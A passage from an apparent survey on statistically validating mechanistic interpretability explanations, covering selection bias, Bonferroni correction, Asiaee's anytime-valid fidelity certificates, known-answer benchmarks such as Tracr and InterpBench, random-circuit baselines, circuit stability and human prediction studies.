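A search that returns the candidate with the best score selects partly for luck. Suppose a rule has a true precision of 0.90, so it is wrong in one case out of ten. It still scores 50 out of 50 on a random sample with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If a search tries 1,000 independent rules of this kind, about five will get a perfect score, and the probability that at least one does is about 99%.

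The remedy is to test the selected rule on data that played no part in the search. On 50 new inputs, the rule gets 45 right on average and has only a 0.5% chance of another perfect score. If researchers adjust the rule after a disappointing result, they need new inputs for the next test, because the first 50 have become part of the search.

Researchers without fresh data can use a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted risk of error by the number of candidates. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, use it when they test whether each edge in a circuit is unnecessary. For a single rule, 29 correct predictions in a row show with 95% confidence that its precision is above 0.90, since 0.9^29 is just under 5%. With 1,000 candidates, the accepted risk for each falls to 0.005%, and the selected rule needs 94 correct predictions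 in a row. The correction doesn't require the candidates to be independent, which helps because rules in a real search often share conditions and test inputs.

The number of samples the correction requires grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. Estimating one rule's precision to within 0.05 took about 740 samples, but with 1,000 candidates it takes about 2,100. If the search could have returned any set of 68 edges from the 32,000 in GPT-2 Small, it takes about 97,000, and if it could have returned a set of any size, it takes 4.4 million. Limiting the size of the circuit therefore reduces the number of samples needed, because there are fewer small circuits to choose from. In every case, though, 740 fresh samples that the search did not use would be enough.

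### Certified Interventional Fidelity

Researchers often look at test results as they arrive, stop when the evidence seems strong enough, or concentrate on cases where the explanation seems weak. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, July 2026) introduces a method, CIF, whose error bounds remain valid under these practices. CIF measures how faithful a proposed explanation is, but doesn't search for explanations.

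CIF estimates an average:

θ = the mean of Y(X, I), with input X drawn from D and intervention I drawn from Π

Y is a score between 0 and 1. The researcher has to state both distributions, D and Π, before testing. When the test measures the fidelity of a simplified network, Y is 1 if that network disagrees with the original after matching interventions on both, and fidelity is F = 1 − θ. If the interventions are swaps between two runs, F is the IIA described earlier.

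For circuits, Y can instead measure how much of a behaviour a set of components restores. Suppose a language model scores "Mary" 4 points above "John" on the original prompt and 2 points below on a corrupted one. If copying a few attention heads' activations from the original run into the corrupted run raises the difference to 3.4, the recovery is (3.4 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.9.

With a fixed number of runs n, the estimate is within √(ln(2/δ) / 2n) of the true value with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee fails if the researcher checks repeatedly and stops at a favourable moment, because each check is another chance of a lucky result. CIF's simplest solution divides δ among all possible stopping points, giving the nth a share of 6δ/(π²n²). The shares add up to δ, so the probability that the true value is ever outside the bounds is at most δ, whenever the researcher stops. At δ = 0.05 and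 n = 1,000, this widens the margin from 0.043 to 0.095.

A second kind of bound is much tighter when the scores vary little. Imagine a gambler who doubts that the disagreement rate is as high as 10%. She starts with one unit of money and bets against disagreement on each run. If the rate really is 10%, the bets are fair, and her money has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. If it does reach 20, we can reject a rate of 10% with 95% confidence. With the largest bet that CIF allows, each run without disagreement multiplies her money by 1 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 1.05, so 62 such runs are enough. If the number of runs had been fixed in advance, 29 would have been enough, so the freedom to stop at any time roughly doubles the number of runs needed here.

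CIF mixes two sources of interventions so that researchers can look for failures without distorting the average. A fraction α comes from any distribution the researcher chooses, which she may change after each run, and the rest come from Π. CIF weights each score by the intervention's probability under Π divided by its probability under the mixture. Suppose α is 0.3 and a suspicious intervention has probability 0.01 under Π and 0.5 under the researcher's distribution. Its probability under the mixture is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.157, so its score gets a weight of 0.01/0.157, or about 0.06. No weight can exceed 1/(1 − α), which keeps a single result from dominating the estimate.

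Asiaee tested CIF on a digit classifier with two hidden layers of 512 units each, after simplifying the second layer in several ways. Each test took two images and swapped each remaining unit's value between them with probability p. With 256 units kept, the results were:

| Simplification | F at p = 0.5 | F at p = 0.1 | Tests to certify F ≥ 0.90 at p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the units that vary most | 0.689 | 0.990 | 64 |
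| Merge units with learned linear maps | 0.559 | 0.984 | 93 |
| Keep random units | 0.521 | 0.954 | 249 |

The last column uses the betting bounds. The simpler bounds needed 1,141, 1,219 and 3,549 tests respectively. No simplification reached 0.90 at p = 0.5, so whether an abstraction counts as faithful depends on how many units the test swaps. A fourth method, structured pruning, scored about 0.10 even when it kept 384 units, while keeping 384 random units scored 0.988. Guessing among ten digits would also score 0.10, so something may have gone wrong in the pruning condition.

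Asiaee measured how well sets of 3 to 13 attention heads in GPT-2 Small restored the model's behaviour on the names task. Average recovery was between 0.959 and 0.972. Certifying a recovery of at least 0.90 took 102 tests for the 13-head circuit and 110 for a 3-head circuit. Certifying at least 0.95 took 357 and 840 tests, respectively. Both circuits pass, so the certificate alone gives little reason to prefer the larger one.

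In a comparison over five random seeds, adaptive sampling, which looks for failures, took a median of 118 tests to show that a poor abstraction had a fidelity below 0.70, while ordinary sampling from Π took 88. Adaptive sampling took a median of 3,800 tests to show that a better abstraction had a fidelity above 0.90, while ordinary sampling took 1,217. Asiaee concludes that adaptive sampling is more useful for finding failures than for certifying high fidelity. That is true as a comparison between the two tasks, but ordinary sampling had the lower median in both.

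A certificate covers the average score under the chosen D and Π, and only if the explanation was chosen before the test. If a researcher tests 1,000 explanations and reports the best, CIF's simplest correction divides δ by 1,000. The gambler then has to reach 20,000 units, which takes 203 runs without disagreement instead of 62. The average score can also be high when an explanation always fails on a rare intervention, and only a verifier could rule that out.

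The certificate also doesn't show that the score measures the right thing. The flexible maps that matched an algorithm to untrained language models would receive a certificate, because their IIA on the tested distribution really was high. Asiaee distinguishes estimating a quantity reliably from identifying the network's causal structure, and CIF does only the first.

### Networks with a known answer

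To check whether a search returns the right mechanism, researchers need networks whose mechanism they already know. They can make such networks by compiling programs into transformers, as in the tests of ACDC described earlier. Tracr, a tool that Lindner and colleagues released in 2023, does this for simple programs such as one that reverses a sequence.

Researchers can also use such networks to check the tests themselves. Shi and colleagues devised three strict criteria for a circuit: it performs as well as the full model, removing it leaves no information about the task in the rest of the model, and it has no unnecessary edges. Two compiled circuits met all three. Of four circuits that researchers had found by hand in trained transformers, one met two criteria, one met only the third, and the two in GPT-2 Small met none. The criteria can therefore be met, and the failures in trained models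 probably reflect something about those circuits.

But compiled transformers are unlike trained ones. Most of their weights and activations are zero, and each feature is stored separately, whereas trained networks often store several features in the same neurons. A search method could do well on compiled transformers by exploiting these properties.

To get more realistic networks, *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trains new transformers to imitate the compiled ones. Training repeatedly replaces an internal value computed on one input with the value computed on another, both in the compiled network and in the matching part of the new one, and penalises any difference between their outputs. This doesn't guarantee that the new network uses only the intended circuit. For example, suppose the target is 3x + 2, and the new network has three units, a, u and v, that all equal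 x. If the intended circuit contains only a, but the output is 3a + 2 + u − v, then replacing a always gives the right result, even though u and v also affect the output. *InterpBench* therefore also replaces the values of units outside the circuit, and penalises any change in the output.

The collection contains 86 networks: 85 imitate compiled programs, and one performs a simplified version of the names task. Gupta and colleagues used 16 of the 85 to compare search methods. ACDC did best overall, although integrated gradients did about as well statistically, and plain attribution patching did poorly. ACDC also clearly beat subnetwork probing, which had previously seemed competitive.

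Mueller and colleagues trained one more network with a known circuit for the names task. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random edge from the circuit above a random edge from outside, so 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5 on average. Next to these scores are the same methods' distances from the full model on GPT-2 Small, where the true circuit is unknown:

| Method | Known circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 Small, names (lower is better) |
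|---|---|---|
| Random edges | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| Attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients on inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 |
| Integrated gradients on activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |
| Learned mask | 0.74 | 0.03 |

The two columns rank the methods very differently. Exact patching was best on GPT-2 Small but worse than guessing on the known circuit. Patching with average values did badly on GPT-2 Small, where the evaluation patches with counterfactual values and so favours methods that do the same. On the known circuit, where this advantage disappears, average values did slightly better than counterfactual values. But the known circuit is only one small network, and the random score of 0.44 shows that chance can affect the results.

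Gupta and colleagues present some evidence that their networks resemble trained ones. In the layer they plot, the weights have a similar distribution to those of an ordinarily trained transformer. When they removed the components that ACDC rejected at various thresholds, the accuracy of their networks was closer to that of ordinary transformers than the accuracy of compiled networks was. However, the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because training continued until every swap on the validation data gave the right result. They suggest that this could explain why subnetwork probing and plain attribution patching, which rely on gradients, did badly. Their ranking of the methods may therefore partly reflect how they built the networks.

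They describe the benchmark as a worst case, meaning that a method that fails on it will also fail on the largest language models. The small gradients make this doubtful, because a method could fail for a reason that is absent from ordinary networks. Success on the benchmark is also limited evidence, because each network is tiny and runs a single algorithm. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) notes more generally that results on synthetic networks may not carry over to naturally trained transformers.

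Networks with known answers are also hard to produce. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) tried to extend InterpBench with 30 more programs, but only eight succeeded. One program took too long to compile, and 21 of the trained networks did not reproduce their program's behaviour on held-out inputs. The benchmarks also mostly test whether a search finds the right part of a network. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) builds on InterpBench to test descriptions of what each component does, a problem it considers largely neglected.

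### Random explanations of the same size

A high fidelity score is impressive only if most explanations of the same size score lower. In Asiaee's experiment with p = 0.1, the network that kept the units that vary most was certified to have F ≥ 0.90, but so was the network that kept 256 random units. The first certificate is correct, but it doesn't show that choosing units by their variance helped. The evidence for that is the network's higher fidelity, 0.990 compared with 0.954 for the random units.

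Shi and colleagues turn this comparison into a test for circuits. They build 100 random circuits from paths between the model's input and output, and ask whether the proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of them. The random circuits can be larger than the proposed one, which makes the test harder. Both hand-made circuits in GPT-2 Small met none of the strict criteria, but they passed this test even against random circuits with 90% of the model's edges, so they are far from arbitrary.

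About half of the edges in the hand-made circuit for predicting years could be removed without loss of fidelity, as could about a fifth of the edges in the circuit for names. Beating random circuits is evidence that a circuit contains important parts, but not that it is as small as it could be.

A search that tries many circuits can beat a single random circuit just by having more attempts. If the search tests 1,000 circuits, a fair baseline is the best of 1,000 random circuits of the same size, with the final comparison made on fresh data. Beating that baseline supports the claim that the search order is useful.

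The search and the test must also count a circuit's size in the same way. If a circuit includes only 2 of a component's 50 outgoing edges, many studies still keep all 50 when they test it, so they test a larger circuit than the search reported. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* warns that this can make the circuit look better than it is. For a fair comparison in such a test, random circuits must also keep all of their components' outgoing edges.

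### Repeating the search

A search may return a different explanation with another random seed or sample of data. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard measured this variation in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) for circuits in GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They made 100 new datasets by sampling prompts with replacement from the original dataset, so each new dataset repeated some prompts and left out others. They ran the entire search on each. In other experiments they rephrased the prompts, changed the counterfactual inputs or varied the search's settings.

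Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits' edges with the Jaccard score and measured how often each circuit's answer differed from the full model's. They report that the circuits were highly unstable under nearly every kind of change.

Part of the problem was that an edge's importance in GPT-2 Small varied considerably from one prompt to another, even when computed exactly, so its average depends on which prompts a researcher uses. Gradient estimates added more noise. The final step turns scores into a yes-or-no choice, which can magnify a small difference. If the cut-off is 0.50, an edge whose average moves from 0.51 to 0.49 drops out of the circuit.

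Circuits with low overlap may still be good, since a network may contain several equally faithful ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites earlier work which found that overlap is no substitute for measuring faithfulness. If repeated searches return different circuits that all pass on fresh data, the results support the claim that each circuit is sufficient, but not that it is the only one.

A stable result is evidence that the explanation doesn't depend on an accident of sampling. But a stable explanation can also be wrong, because a search can make the same mistake every time, as greedy deletion does on the earlier XOR network.

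### Inputs from outside the search

Fresh data usually come from the same source as the search data, and so share the same peculiarities. For the names task, Mueller and colleagues therefore keep a private test set with names and objects that don't appear in the public data. Researchers upload their circuits and never see the private prompts. If a circuit passes, that is some evidence that it describes how the model handles such sentences, and not only those with "Mary" and "John".

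Private test sets still need enough examples. The private set has 1,000 prompts for the names task but, according to Arad and colleagues, only 50 for multiple-choice questions. With so few prompts, a gain as small as the averaging method's 0.01 on that task could easily be noise.

A stricter version searches for inputs on which the explanation fails. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* cites work by uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, who found that circuits generalise poorly to adversarially chosen examples. Such a failure refutes a claim that the model always uses the circuit to perform the task, but not a claim about average behaviour on ordinary prompts. How much this matters depends on where people will use the explanation, so, as Dasgupta and colleagues point out, they may need to reassess faithfulness in every new setting.

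### Predictions by people

None of these checks shows that an explanation helps anyone. Showing that requires a study in which people predict the system's behaviour on new inputs, as in the Anchors study. A script that stands in for users, like the one used for Fanoos, is not enough.

The comparison group matters most, because people learn about a system just from seeing examples of its behaviour. This group should see the same examples for the same length of time, but without explanations. A third group could receive an explanation of a different system. If it does as well as the group with the real explanation, the benefit came from something other than the explanation's content. The study should also record how often people decline to answer, as the Anchors study did.

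These studies need more answers than they usually get. A study needs about 290 answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 80% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs more if each person gives several answers, because one person's answers tend to be similar.

Good predictions are evidence that an explanation is useful for a certain task and audience, but a useful explanation can still describe the wrong mechanism, as with the two loan networks at the start. To test a claim about the mechanism, a study would have to ask people to predict what happens when someone overwrites an internal value, then compare their answers with the network's actual response.
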